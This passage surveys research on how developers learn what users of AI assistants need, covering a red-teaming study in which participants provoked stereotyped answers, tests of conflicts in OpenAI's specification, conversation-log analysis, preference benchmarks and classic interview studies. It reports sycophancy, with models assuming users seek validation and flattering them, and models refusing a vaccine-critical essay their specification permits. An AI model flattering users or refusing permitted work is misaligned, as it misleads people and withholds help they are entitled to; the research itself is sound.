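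After 20 minutes of training, participants had 45 minutes to draw out answers that stereotyped people like them. Most used ChatGPT. They saved each conversation, marked the decisive passage, rated the harm and explained their rating. They could also mark an answer as too ambiguous to judge. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Since everyone was trying to provoke prejudice, these numbers don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

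In the most common kind of harmful answer the researchers found, with 35 examples, the model took for granted that regional universities or their graduates were inferior. In 27 cases, it described real inequalities as facts, without criticism or context. One participant said such an answer was factual but presented "as an unchangeable reality", which left her feeling helpless. Participants found these answers hard to judge, and many made themselves rate arguments based on data as safe even though they felt uncomfortable.

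A developer could turn that discomfort into a rule. When an assistant explains why one group does worse than another, it should include causes outside people's control, such as family income and where they grew up, and should not imply that the gap is permanent. The rule would also protect people who never see the conversation, such as a regional graduate whose application a recruiter is discussing with an assistant.

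Kim and colleagues believe that outsiders would miss many of these subtle harms. They cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than others did. Their own study included no outsiders, so they couldn't measure how much lived experience added.

In 22 of the failed attempts, the model proposed fairer standards, for example that someone should judge a blind date by personality and values. Some participants found such replies comforting or even moving. Red teams can easily get positive rules by recording the answers that testers welcome as well as those they reject.

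Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the task. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One man felt ashamed of trying to make the model call him inferior, even though he never succeeded. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the model's answers and how much from spending 45 minutes on a painful subject. Yet 14 of the 20 participants would have liked more time, and many were proud to help protect others. They earned 38 dollars for a session of up to two and a half hours, which seems low for such difficult work.

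### Testing the rules themselves

A rule can also fail because it conflicts with another. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by generating requests in which an assistant can't fully serve two values at once. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. Language models then wrote a request for each pair, plus versions in which the user leans towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios.

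Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each scenario, another model described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched the twelve answers to this scale. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are model $i$'s scores on the two values, the disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

$$D = \max\{\mathrm{SD}(r_1,\dots,r_{12}),\ \mathrm{SD}(s_1,\dots,s_{12})\}.$$

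For instance, if six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the researchers' threshold for high disagreement.

They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which they considered the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. In the table, a model fails if the judges found its answer non-compliant or ambiguous.

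| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When all five models fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. In one such case, a request could serve legitimate research but also carried some risk. Helping would break a safety rule, and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions. All five failed 4.6 times as often in cases where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in the random sample, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification.

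On a more modest reading of the table, disagreement may mostly pick out difficult requests, where every kind of failure is more common. Among scenarios in which at least one model failed, all five failed in about 5 per cent of the random sample and 6 per cent of the sample with high disagreement, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues have a reply: when answers differ widely, one would expect at least one to be acceptable, so it is significant that universal failure doesn't become rarer.

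Agreement or disagreement among models doesn't prove whether a specification is sound. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, the models all refused, and the judges passed them all. Only some of the models also suggested other ways to stay safe. Most users would surely prefer those responses, but the specification gave the judges no reason to.

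Models can also differ because of their training. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind changes to the specification and can't cover every situation. So when five of its models disagree, or all fail, the cause may be their training rather than the specification's wording.

The judges often disagreed too. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and their overall kappa was 0.42. They split, for example, over a homeschooling plan that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge found no false statement in it, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent if a single judge's objection was enough. The method is an easy way to choose which cases people should read, but it doesn't count faults reliably.

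### Meeting a specification and having the right one

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, notes that red teams usually test a finished system and suggests that testers also search the specification itself for loopholes.

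An assistant could pass every test of the citation rule by answering each request for sources with "I know of none that I can confirm". It would never invent an article, but the student would have nothing to read. The tester could close this loophole by requiring the assistant to give the sources it does know. But the rule might still not meet the student's need, and looking for loopholes would not reveal this. Perhaps she asked for three articles only because her teacher requires three, and she really needs help understanding the one she has already found. The team would have to learn that from her, or from what she asks the assistant next.

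## Evidence from users' conversations with assistants

Suppose the student gets two real articles on Norwegian lighthouses and then types, "What does the first one mean by 'light dues'?" Nobody asked her what she needed, but her question suggests that she needed help with the reading more than she needed a third article. Researchers can look for messages like this in records of past conversations. The assistant can also ask her what she needs, or infer it, during the conversation.

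Conversation records show what people did when they had their own work to finish and no researcher was choosing the questions, so they are evidence of revealed preferences. But users rarely explain why they typed something, so whoever reads the records still has to infer the reason.

### Traces of an unmet need

Corrections, rephrased requests, added constraints and abandoned conversations are the signs most likely to point to an unstated need. The manager who wanted her sales report on one page could leave any of them, but each can also have another cause.

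| What she does | What she may need | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects: "No, growth was 4.2 per cent" | Her figures left alone | The mistake was in her own report |
| Rephrases: "Make this fit on one page" | An assistant that understands "shorten" | She is trying out wordings, as people do with search engines |
| Adds a constraint: "Keep the warning about the two regions" | To hear about any caveat it cuts | A colleague has just told her to put it in |
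| Stops replying | A better page than the one she got | The page was fine and she sent it to the board |

Abandonment is the hardest to interpret, because satisfied and dissatisfied users can leave the same record. Added constraints are also difficult, because the record shows when the manager typed the constraint but not when she began to want it. She may have taken the warning for granted all along, or thought of it only when she saw a page without it.

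A careful reader of these conversations notes what the assistant had just done, what the user did next, and at least one explanation for the user's action other than an unstated need. A single correction means little, but if 30 people with different documents all restore numbers that the assistant had rounded, the other explanations become much less plausible. The team can then write the need on a note and sort it with the notes from interviews.

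### Follow-ups in writing sessions

*Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) studied 250,000 writing sessions with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. All the sessions were in English and took place between April 2023 and October 2024. A language model sorted users' messages into original requests and 11 kinds of follow-up, and the researchers validated its sorting by hand.

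The common follow-ups, such as revising the request, asking a question about the text or asking for more versions, each appeared in 18 to 30 per cent of sessions. Praise, complaints and thanks each appeared in only 1 to 5 per cent. A developer who waits for users to complain will therefore miss most of what they reveal. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) cites other research that found explicit feedback in as many as 30 per cent of chats. That figure is higher at least partly because it includes rephrased requests.

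Mysore and colleagues then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find kinds of follow-up that occur together. Seven patterns accounted for 80 to 85 per cent of the variation. The high percentage is less striking than it sounds because most of the patterns consist of a single kind of follow-up. If the 11 kinds had been unrelated and equally variable, any seven would have accounted for 64 per cent.

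The links between what people ask for and how they follow up are more useful. One user, who sold handmade shoes, asked for an eye-catching email subject line, got one, and then asked for ten more. People who wanted catchy text often asked for more versions, and the researchers concluded that they were brainstorming, so this user probably wasn't rejecting the first subject line. A developer could have the assistant offer several subject lines at once.

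People who wanted a cover letter or a speech often added facts that only they knew, such as a personal story. The assistant could ask for these facts before it writes. Others asked questions to learn the conventions of a document. For example, one user reviewing an intern's three months at City Hall asked what else to put under areas for improvement.

Mysore and colleagues couldn't ask these people what they had wanted, so two of the researchers read example conversations and interpreted them. The team also kept only sessions in which the user wrote at least twice, so anyone who left after the first answer, satisfied or not, is missing from the results. That requirement and the language filter reduced 20.5 million Copilot sessions to 2.8 million, before the researchers picked out the writing tasks.

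### Turning follow-ups into a test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, used follow-ups to build a test called ExpectBench. They started with 4.8 million conversations, also from WildChat, and kept those with 3 to 15 turns. They dropped coding and mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. A language model then read each first request together with the user's later messages and listed what the user had expected of the answer. They told it to leave out new requests, mechanical instructions, and anything the user had not at least implied. The test has 12,000 conversations in nine languages and 34,876 expectations, about three per conversation.

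In one of these conversations, an applicant for a teaching job asks for a cover letter based on his résumé. He then asks for three paragraphs without his phone number and email address. Next he wants the letter less grandiose but more fun, and when the new version sounds too excited, he asks for a witty joke. Later he wants it to mention that he has just come back to America from China, and to leave out a teaching framework. Finally, he returns to an earlier version and asks only to shorten it and remove the framework.

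The model extracted five expectations from this: a concise letter, a personable tone with subtle humour, specific references to the résumé, the return from China, and a smooth connection between that story and the rest. It left out the phone number and the framework, although both are easy to check and he had asked twice to remove the framework. The ban on mechanical instructions may explain the omissions. Such a ban could filter out must-be needs, which often sound mechanical when stated.

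Li, Wang and colleagues believe the applicant had these expectations from the beginning. That may be true of the length, but he seems to have worked out the tone by reading drafts, because he asked for more fun, disliked the result and tried again.

To score a model, the researchers give it only the first request. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rates the answer from 1 to 5 on each expectation, counting only what the answer explicitly fulfils. On a sample of 283 expectations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of four human annotators and a kappa of 0.63. GPT-4o also scored highest of the six models tested, averaging 2.72. The other five, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. All six did better on coherence and consistency than on practical insight and following instructions.

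The researchers also had the models guess users' expectations from the first request. If $E(q)$ is the set of expectations extracted for request $q$ and $\hat{E}_k(q)$ is the set of $k$ guesses, the coverage over $N$ requests is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{|E(q)\cap \hat{E}_k(q)|}{|E(q)|}.$$

A model that guessed one of a user's three expectations scored one third for that request. With ten guesses per request, the best model covered only about 40 per cent of expectations. The researchers conclude that models fall short mainly because they don't infer what users value. They also trained a small add-on that gives the model an estimate of the user's expectations, but it raised one model's overall score only from 2.17 to 2.37 and another's from 2.39 to 2.50.

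By design, the test contains only needs that the first answer did not meet. Needs that the original assistant met, which probably include most must-be needs, led to no follow-up and so are not in the test. The scores therefore don't mean that assistants meet about half of users' needs. A new model could meet nine needs out of ten and still score badly if it missed the same one as the original assistant.

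Some of the expectations were also hard to guess. One user wanted descriptions of six countries for a medieval fantasy game and supplied nine headings, none of them about location. In later messages, the user asked which countries bordered each other and which real civilisations could serve as inspiration. GPT-4o had filled in every heading and scored 1 and 2. If it had asked about the map instead of guessing, it would probably still have scored 1 under the scoring rules, because asking a question doesn't fulfil an expectation. None of the six models was among the leading ones in 2026, so the scores don't measure how far the best current assistants fall short.

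### Preferences that depend on the situation

An assistant that remembers past conversations could use them to infer what a user needs now. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell which past conversations matter. In one example, a researcher who wants help with a paper prefers to emphasise classical methods when she writes with Dr Chen, because the two have disagreed before, and computational methods when she writes with Dr Park. An assistant that remembered only "prefers classical methods" would emphasise the wrong methods in a paper with Dr Park.

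The 756 histories in the test are synthetic. A language model invented 252 people and their preferences, and simulated users then hinted at those preferences by criticising an assistant's answers. Human annotators checked that the preferences were visible in the conversations, and the researchers edited about 9 per cent of the histories. Each history contains eight past conversations and a new request. A third of the histories contain no conflict, a third include an opposite preference in another situation, and in the rest the user has changed their mind.

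The model has to write out the preference that applies to the new request. *Precision* is the share of its statements that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the right answer that they cover. If the right answer has three parts and the model gives four, two of them correct, its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 67 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ten models, had a precision of 49 per cent and a recall of 65 per cent. When it was given only the relevant conversations, these rose to 70 and 85 per cent.

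Models had much less trouble acting on a preference than finding it. When told the right preference, seven of the ten models wrote answers that scored above 9 out of 10. The models were best at finding the preferences of users who had changed their minds, apparently because the models favoured recent conversations. This would work badly for the researcher if she had last written with the other colleague.

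Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. Of DeepSeek-R1's 50, 86 per cent applied a preference from the wrong situation, and only 2 per cent contained a preference with no basis in the conversations. So an assistant can misjudge what a user wants even when everything it has stored about her is true. The simulated users always named the person or place that mattered, which made the task easier than it would be with real users. However, the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

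### Having the assistant ask

In *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), a language model asks the user questions and uses the answers to predict what she wants. Li, Tamkin and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to making users write everything down.

The model first gets a short description of the task, such as recommending news articles. It asks the user a question, she answers in her own words, and it chooses its next question based on all her answers so far. After five minutes, the model reads the whole exchange and predicts how she would judge cases that did not come up.

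The researchers tried three kinds of question. The model could make up an example, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and ask whether the user would read it. It could ask a yes-or-no question about a topic such as health. Or it could ask an open question, such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why, which resembles laddering. In the researchers' illustration, a reader writes down her interests as science, artificial intelligence and outer space. She says that she plays tennis and reads a lot about it only when the model asks about her hobbies.

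In the experiments, 388 people each did one of three tasks: choosing articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses are valid. Some spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, while others spent the same time writing a description of what they wanted. In the article task, two further groups labelled real articles as ones they would or wouldn't read. Everyone then judged the same test cases for their task. When the model gave a 0.8 probability that someone would like an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers measured how much the answers improved this score and how quickly.

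Open questions worked better than written descriptions in the article and email address tasks, and about equally well in the stolen bread task. They also worked better than labelled examples in the article task. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing descriptions, and often less so. Those who answered the model's questions judged the test cases much like those who wrote descriptions, so the questions probably didn't change their views much overall.

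With only 20 to 30 people for each method and task, the study could have missed smaller differences. It measured how well a model from 2023 predicted people's judgments, but didn't test whether anyone was happier with an assistant's work. The email task also measured what people believed about addresses more than what they needed.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues describe the general aim as keeping

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f,\hat{f}(s))\right]$$

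as small as possible. Here $s$ is what the user has told the model, $C$ is the effort this took, and $A$ is the gap between her real preferences $f$ and the model's estimate $\hat{f}$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express how much each matters. For the manager, ten seconds spent on "May I round the figures?" is a small price for avoiding trouble at the board meeting. If she had asked for a limerick, the same ten seconds might be a waste. The experiments fixed the time at five minutes, so they don't show when an assistant should stop asking.

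### When the user doesn't know yet

A clarifying question helps only if the user can answer it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so she asks for "a unique tone". When the assistant asks which tone, she doesn't know. She finds an emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. She realises only after several more turns that she wants an essay that is restrained but still reveals something personal.

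The researchers trained models to help with this by having them talk to simulated users. Each user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific, for instance from an animal to a pet to a cat. At first the user can express only the vague ones. If the model shows a poem about a cat or asks directly about cats at the right moment, the user discovers the wish for a cat and can mention it from then on. Asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't lead the user to discover it. The model earns a point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

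The researchers trained two small models on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. In five of the six comparisons, the trained models uncovered 4 to 14 per cent more of the simulated wishes than the best alternative, and in the sixth they did no better. Models that mostly asked clarifying questions did poorly, partly because the test was designed so that simulated users can't answer a general question about a wish they haven't discovered.

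The researchers therefore also recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84 per cent rated the conversation 7 or higher out of 10, compared with 78 per cent for the original model and 72 per cent for the original model with instructions to help users explore. With about 25 people per model, these gaps amount to only one to three people. The comments are more informative. Some participants felt the trained model had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised". One complained that the model had deleted an idea when asked only to adjust it.

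Kim and colleagues assume that people would recognise what they want if they saw it. They acknowledge that a user may have no direction, and that an assistant then has more influence over what she comes to want. If the assistant offers her three tones and she picks one, the record will show a preference, but she might have picked a fourth if the assistant had offered it.

Shopping is a convenient setting for studying needs that users haven't yet recognized, because products have clear features and first-time buyers often discover which features matter only by looking at real options. *Beyond expert users* (2026) introduces CoShop, a test in which an assistant helps a simulated shopper who forms preferences along the way. For example, a person buying her first tent may not care about its packed size until the assistant points out that one model won't fit on a bicycle. The test scores the shopper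 and the assistant as a team. A shopper who has formed too few preferences can't reliably tell the target product from similar ones, so she will have to guess if the assistant only asks what she already wants.

Leading models failed to help these shoppers develop their preferences, even though the test makes this easy. A single action by the assistant is enough to form a preference, and the shoppers never forget or change one. Real buyers may need several examples and may change their minds. A developer still couldn't learn from a low score whether real shoppers want this kind of help.

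*AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping test, includes several kinds of preference that would look alike in a real record. Some shoppers leave out a requirement. Others form a preference only when they see an unusual option, would accept a second choice but be less satisfied, or want something the shop doesn't sell. A shopper who types "actually, the green one" may have wanted green all along, liked it when she saw it, or settled for it because blue was unavailable. A developer who treats the message as a wish for green in all three cases will misread at least one of them.

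### What models assume about users

An assistant that asks no questions still bases its answer on a guess about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the three most likely views of a user's state of mind, to make these guesses explicit. They call the guesses "assumptions" as shorthand and don't claim that models think as people do. They were mainly interested in *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

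For requests about personal conflicts and advice, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". It appeared in 12 to 16 per cent of these descriptions on average, and in more than a quarter of those by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini for one set of posts. For ordinary WildChat requests, the top phrases were mostly about creative writing. The researchers also found patterns inside the models that correspond to these assumptions. Changing these patterns made the answers less sycophantic, which suggests that the models did not simply make up the descriptions when asked.

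However, that set of posts comes from an internet forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts whose writers were in the wrong. Some of those writers were probably seeking validation. To find out whether people want the same from an assistant, Cheng and colleagues ran a user study comparing what people expect when they ask an AI and another person identical questions. People expected more objective and informative answers from the AI. The researchers think that models don't account for this difference because they learned from conversations between people.

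This is a clear case of an unstated need, since hardly anyone who asks "Was I wrong?" says that they want more than comfort. It suggests that when someone asks an assistant to judge their behaviour, the assistant should by default give an honest assessment, and comfort them if they ask for it or are plainly in distress. But people may expect a machine to be objective and still dislike an objective judgment that goes against them.

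That makes it dangerous to rely on satisfaction when reading records. Suppose the manager asks whether it was all right to leave the warning out of her page, and the assistant says it was a sensible decision. She thanks it and comes back the next day. Both look like success, while a user who got an honest answer may have argued or left. A developer who trains on such signals will reward flattery. It would be safer to have people who know the facts judge the answers, and to treat users' thanks as evidence about tone at most.

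### People and needs missing from the records

Conversation records, like interviews with current subscribers, leave out most people who gave up on an assistant and everyone who never started using one. The heaviest users also leave the most records. Even regular users stop asking for things that have failed before, so a need can disappear from the records while it is still unmet. For example, once the fundraiser stops pasting in grant applications, the records will show no more corrections to the promises in them. To learn about people who have stopped asking or never started, a team has to find and interview them.

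A person or model reading a conversation can also infer a need the user doesn't have. If a user deletes a joke from a speech, an analyst might conclude that she wants a formal tone, when she just didn't find the joke funny. One safeguard is to read the first half of a conversation, write down what the user seems to need, and check that guess against the second half. Another is for the assistant to state its guess and let the user correct it, for example with "I've kept all your figures as they were. Is that right?" The user may agree out of politeness, so what she does with the next document is better evidence than her agreement.

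Conversation records also contain much that people never meant a researcher to see. The ExpectBench example masks the job applicant's email address but prints a name, a street address and a phone number, which may or may not be real. In his first follow-up, he had asked the assistant to take his contact details out of the letter. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because a résumé or a description of a family quarrel can still identify someone.

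Mysore and colleagues warn that a model trained on conversations may also repeat private details to strangers later. Li, Tamkin and colleagues point out that even a few of a user's answers can let someone predict personal traits the user never mentioned. Kim and colleagues recommend letting users control what an assistant stores, or keeping the stored information on users' own devices. These protections also make the records less complete. If users can keep conversations about illness or debt private, developers will see fewer of the needs that people are too embarrassed to mention in an interview.

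## Where the methods agree and differ

A team that reads users' conversations, interviews a few users and surveys many more will get lists of needs that only partly match. The lists may differ because of the methods, or because the team asked different people about different things. A few studies have used several methods side by side, which helps to separate these explanations, though most of them were about products other than AI assistants.

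### Three methods in one company

Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared interviews, focus groups and a survey at a large German IT consultancy. Klünder used all three to find out what users of the same web-based personnel software needed it to explain. Eighteen people gave interviews online, and two focus groups of six met in person. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it. Klünder kept 188 of these responses after removing nonsensical answers and answers such as "I have no needs".

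Nine interviewees, one focus group and all the survey respondents first answered without a list of categories. They then saw the list, which included how the software behaves and how it handles privacy, and could add to their answers. The other nine interviewees and the other focus group had the list from the start. "Distinct" needs are those left after removing repeats within each method.

| | Interviews | Focus group | Survey |
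|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered openly first | 9 | 6 | 188 |
| Distinct needs from open questions | 96 (10.7 per person) | 19 (3.2) | 327 (1.7) |
| Distinct needs once they had also seen the list | 133 (14.8) | 27 (4.5) | 364 (1.9) |
| Distinct needs from others who had the list from the start | 105 (11.7) | 23 (3.8) | not tried |

The number of distinct needs per person is an unfair score for large samples, because each need counts only once, however many people name it. *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, published by the non-profit organisation FHI 360, describes a 2017 trial that shows how misleading this score can be. Guest and colleagues at FHI 360 randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to 40 interviews or 40 focus groups. When asked about the most common health problems in the community, the men in interviews named 31 different problems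 and the men in groups named 32. That is 0.78 different problems per man in the interviews and 0.10 in the groups. But the men named only 36 different problems in all, so the 310 men in groups could not have scored above 0.12 even if they had named every one.

In the German study, repetition explains little of the gap. With repeats included, interviewees still gave 11.4 answers each to the open questions, compared with 2.2 for survey respondents. Interviewees spent nearly 11 minutes on this part and survey respondents about four. Interviews produced 12.7 distinct needs per hour of everyone's time, including the moderator's, compared with 9.2 for the survey and 5.9 for the focus group. The survey, which needs no interviewer, was only modestly behind interviews on this measure.

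When shown the list after the open questions, the nine interviewees named 37 more needs (a gain of 39 per cent) and the 188 survey respondents also named 37 more (11 per cent). People kept their earlier answers, so the totals could not have fallen. A fairer comparison is with the nine interviewees who had the list from the start, and those who saw it later still named 27 per cent more needs than they did. However, the interviews with the list shown later also lasted about four minutes longer, and two or three talkative people could produce such a difference. Asking openly first is sensible anyway, because it shows what people raise without help. None of the nine interviewees who were asked openly first mentioned security or privacy until they saw the list, after which they named three such needs. PRISM's participants also rarely brought up privacy in their open answers.

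Klünder found little overlap between the methods. Of the 133 needs from the interviews that ended with the list, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. Klünder concluded that the methods capture different needs and that companies should combine them.

But two surveys might have differed almost as much. The 188 respondents made 471 mentions of 364 distinct needs, so only 107 mentions were repeats, and at least 257 needs were each mentioned by only one respondent. Another 188 colleagues would probably have missed many of these and added others. Klünder could have estimated how much samples differ by comparing the needs from the two sets of nine interviews, but the study doesn't report how many they shared.

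The study has other weaknesses. One engineer sorted the needs, consulting a second only in doubtful cases, and Klünder ran no significance tests. Explanations are also an unusual thing to ask about, because people tend to say yes to one when they see no drawback. Someone who wants the personnel software to explain its holiday calculation is asking for something extra, whereas the manager with the sales report needs the assistant not to change her figures. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well each method finds must-be needs.

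### Groups and interviews, hour for hour

In *The Voice of the Customer*, Griffin and Hauser (1991) tested whether groups find more needs than individuals. They held nine one-hour interviews and eight two-hour focus groups about a complex piece of office equipment. Six professionals drew up a combined list of 230 customer needs, and two students then checked which needs came from each session.

On average, one focus group produced 50 per cent of the list and two interviews produced 51 per cent. Two groups produced 67 per cent and four interviews 72 per cent. An hour of talk yielded about as many needs in a group of six to eight people as in an interview. Griffin and Hauser found no sign that group members gave each other ideas. The German focus group fits this pattern, since its six members together named 19 needs and two average interviewees would have named about 21.

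Focus groups are still useful because they are best at revealing differences in what users mean, which the count of needs doesn't measure. If a lawyer and a fundraiser discover that they mean different things by "unprofessional", the list of needs may grow by only one, but the team avoids writing a rule that suits neither of them.

The Durham trial also tested whether people hold back in groups. All ten kinds of sensitive disclosure came up more often in the groups than in the interviews. Mental illness, for example, came up 15 times in the 40 groups and six times in the 40 interviews. But the groups included nearly eight times as many men, so it came up about once for every 21 men in groups and once for every seven in interviews. Individual men may still have been more guarded in groups, even though each group gave the researchers more chances to hear a disclosure. The same white woman ran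 all the sessions, which the researchers suggest may have affected the interviews differently from the groups.

### How many interviews it takes

Suppose that a share $p$ of users has a certain need. The chance that a randomly chosen user doesn't have it is $1-p$, and the chance that none of $n$ such users has it is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of hearing about the need at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

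| Share of users with the need | Interviews | Chance of hearing about it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 88% |
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |

Thirty interviews are enough to find a need that one user in ten has, but they will probably miss a need that one in a hundred has. If an assistant has 100 million users, a million of them have that rarer need.

The formula assumes that the team picks users at random and that everyone who has the need mentions it. Interview studies rarely pick users at random, because they recruit through personal contacts or among paying subscribers.

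The second condition fails for unstated needs almost by definition. If only a share $v$ of those who have a need mention it, the chance of finding it in $n$ interviews falls to $1-(1-pv)^n$. If every user has a must-be need but only one in 20 mentions it in an interview, twenty interviews have a 64 per cent chance of finding it. Asking about a recent episode raises $v$, which can help more than adding interviews. If half of the users mentioned the need, five interviews would have a 97 per cent chance of finding it.

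Griffin and Hauser built this into their estimate by working directly with the chance that a customer voices a need. They interviewed 30 people about picnic baskets, coolers and other ways to carry food, and seven analysts or teams of analysts found 220 needs in the transcripts. Many needs were rarely voiced: 38 of them came up in only one interview each, and just one need came up in as many as 24. To allow for these differences, they assumed that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of all needs that $n$ interviews bring up is then

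$$E_n = 1-\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+k}{\alpha+\beta+k}.$$

With estimates of $\alpha = 1.45$ and $\beta = 7.64$, one interview should bring up 16 per cent of the needs, 20 interviews 84 per cent and 30 interviews 90 per cent. Later interviews add fewer new needs because the easy ones come up early.

Griffin and Hauser's rule is that 20 to 30 interviews find 90 to 95 per cent of needs. This slightly overstates the share found for the picnic products, where their own curve doesn't reach 95 per cent until about 54 interviews. It understates the share for the office equipment, where they estimated that the equivalent of 25 interviews had found 98 per cent. They also limit the rule to a fairly uniform group of customers. The users of a general-purpose assistant are more varied, so a study may need 20 interviews with each group, such as lawyers, nurses and students.

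The number of people reading the transcripts matters too. On average, each reader or team found only 54 per cent of the needs. The professional expert was near the bottom of the range, and the engineering teams, who had about half an hour's training, were near the top. Griffin and Hauser suspect that experts have fixed ideas about what a need looks like. This is only a guess, because the comparison included just one expert, but the results are a good reason to have several people read each interview before paying for more interviews.

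Written material can sometimes replace interviews. Timoshenko and Hauser (2018) had analysts search 12,000 sentences from online posts about oral care products for needs that interviews had already found and for new ones. They concluded that such posts are at least as valuable a source as conventional methods. Conversation records would probably require more interpretation, because people post about a toothbrush partly to tell others what they think of it, while a user who corrects an assistant only wants a better result.

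### Users who sort the needs themselves

In the usual form of affinity grouping, the development team sorts the notes. Griffin and Hauser compared this with having customers sort them. For the picnic products, a team of engineering managers who had read all the interviews made a chart together. Separately, 60 students who used such products each sorted the needs, written on cards, into piles and picked one card to represent each pile. The researchers counted how many students had put each pair of cards in the same pile, then used a clustering program to turn the counts into groups.

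The managers' top-level headings were price, container utility, physical characteristics, thermal attributes and convenience, and 139 of their 217 detailed needs fell under convenience. The students' groups included "carries many things", "right size", "easy to move" and "maintains temperatures", and none held more than 39 needs. The managers' headings would fit almost any container, whereas a designer could start work from the students' "easy to move".

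The product team at a consumer-goods company compared its own chart of needs with the customers' version. The team concluded that it had grouped needs by the technology behind them, while customers had grouped them by what the product does. A team that builds assistants could easily do the same. It might file the fundraiser's altered promise under "instruction following" and an invented article under "hallucination", since different engineers work on each. Users might put both under "things I have to check before I send it", which suggests a single remedy for both, an assistant that shows what needs checking.

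These comparisons varied both who sorted the needs and how, because the team sorted by discussion and the customers sorted alone. For a computer product with 469 needs, however, the team and the customers both used group discussion, and their charts still differed in the same way. So who sorts the needs seems to affect the chart even when the method is the same.

There is less evidence that the customers' version is better. It is mainly the judgment of people who saw the charts, including reports from a firm that supplies customer sorting. Nobody tested whether the customers' version led to better products. Customers can also sort only the needs that somebody has already written on a card.

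### Frequent needs and important needs

Researchers often rank needs by how many people mention them. Griffin and Hauser tested this shortcut by asking people to rate the importance of the picnic-product needs, and found that important needs were no more likely to come up in an interview than the rest. Under Kano's model, one reason may be that people seldom mention needs they take for granted. The most common answer in the German survey, given by 17 people, may therefore be less urgent than an answer only one person gave.

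Direct ratings did better in a test at a consumer-goods company. Its developers wrote seven product descriptions, each promising to improve on one main need and leave the others unchanged. Customers' interest in the descriptions closely followed the importance that other customers had given those needs in surveys, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. The researchers also inferred each need's importance from how people's satisfaction with their current product varied with its performance on that need. Inferred importance had a correlation of −0.36 with interest in the descriptions.

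The comparison covers only seven needs, and interest in a description is itself a stated preference, so the comparison doesn't prove that surveys predict what people will buy. Still, the failure of the satisfaction data shows two problems with such ratings. People's ratings of the needs were closely related, so it is hard to separate the effect of each need. People also rated only the product they had chosen. The company's main brand had led the market for over 20 years, yet its average satisfaction score was lower than that of many smaller brands, possibly because a small brand pleases the few people who pick it. An assistant for poets could likewise get higher ratings from its users than a general-purpose assistant gets from everyone else, without being better for most people.

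### Rules from choices, reasons and values

Another way to compare sources is to turn each into a constitution and ask people which they prefer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two lists of ten principles this way. For one list, a language model saw only which of two answers people had picked and guessed the principles behind their picks. For the other, five principles came from the reasons people had written for their picks, and five from what PRISM's participants had said about how AI should behave.

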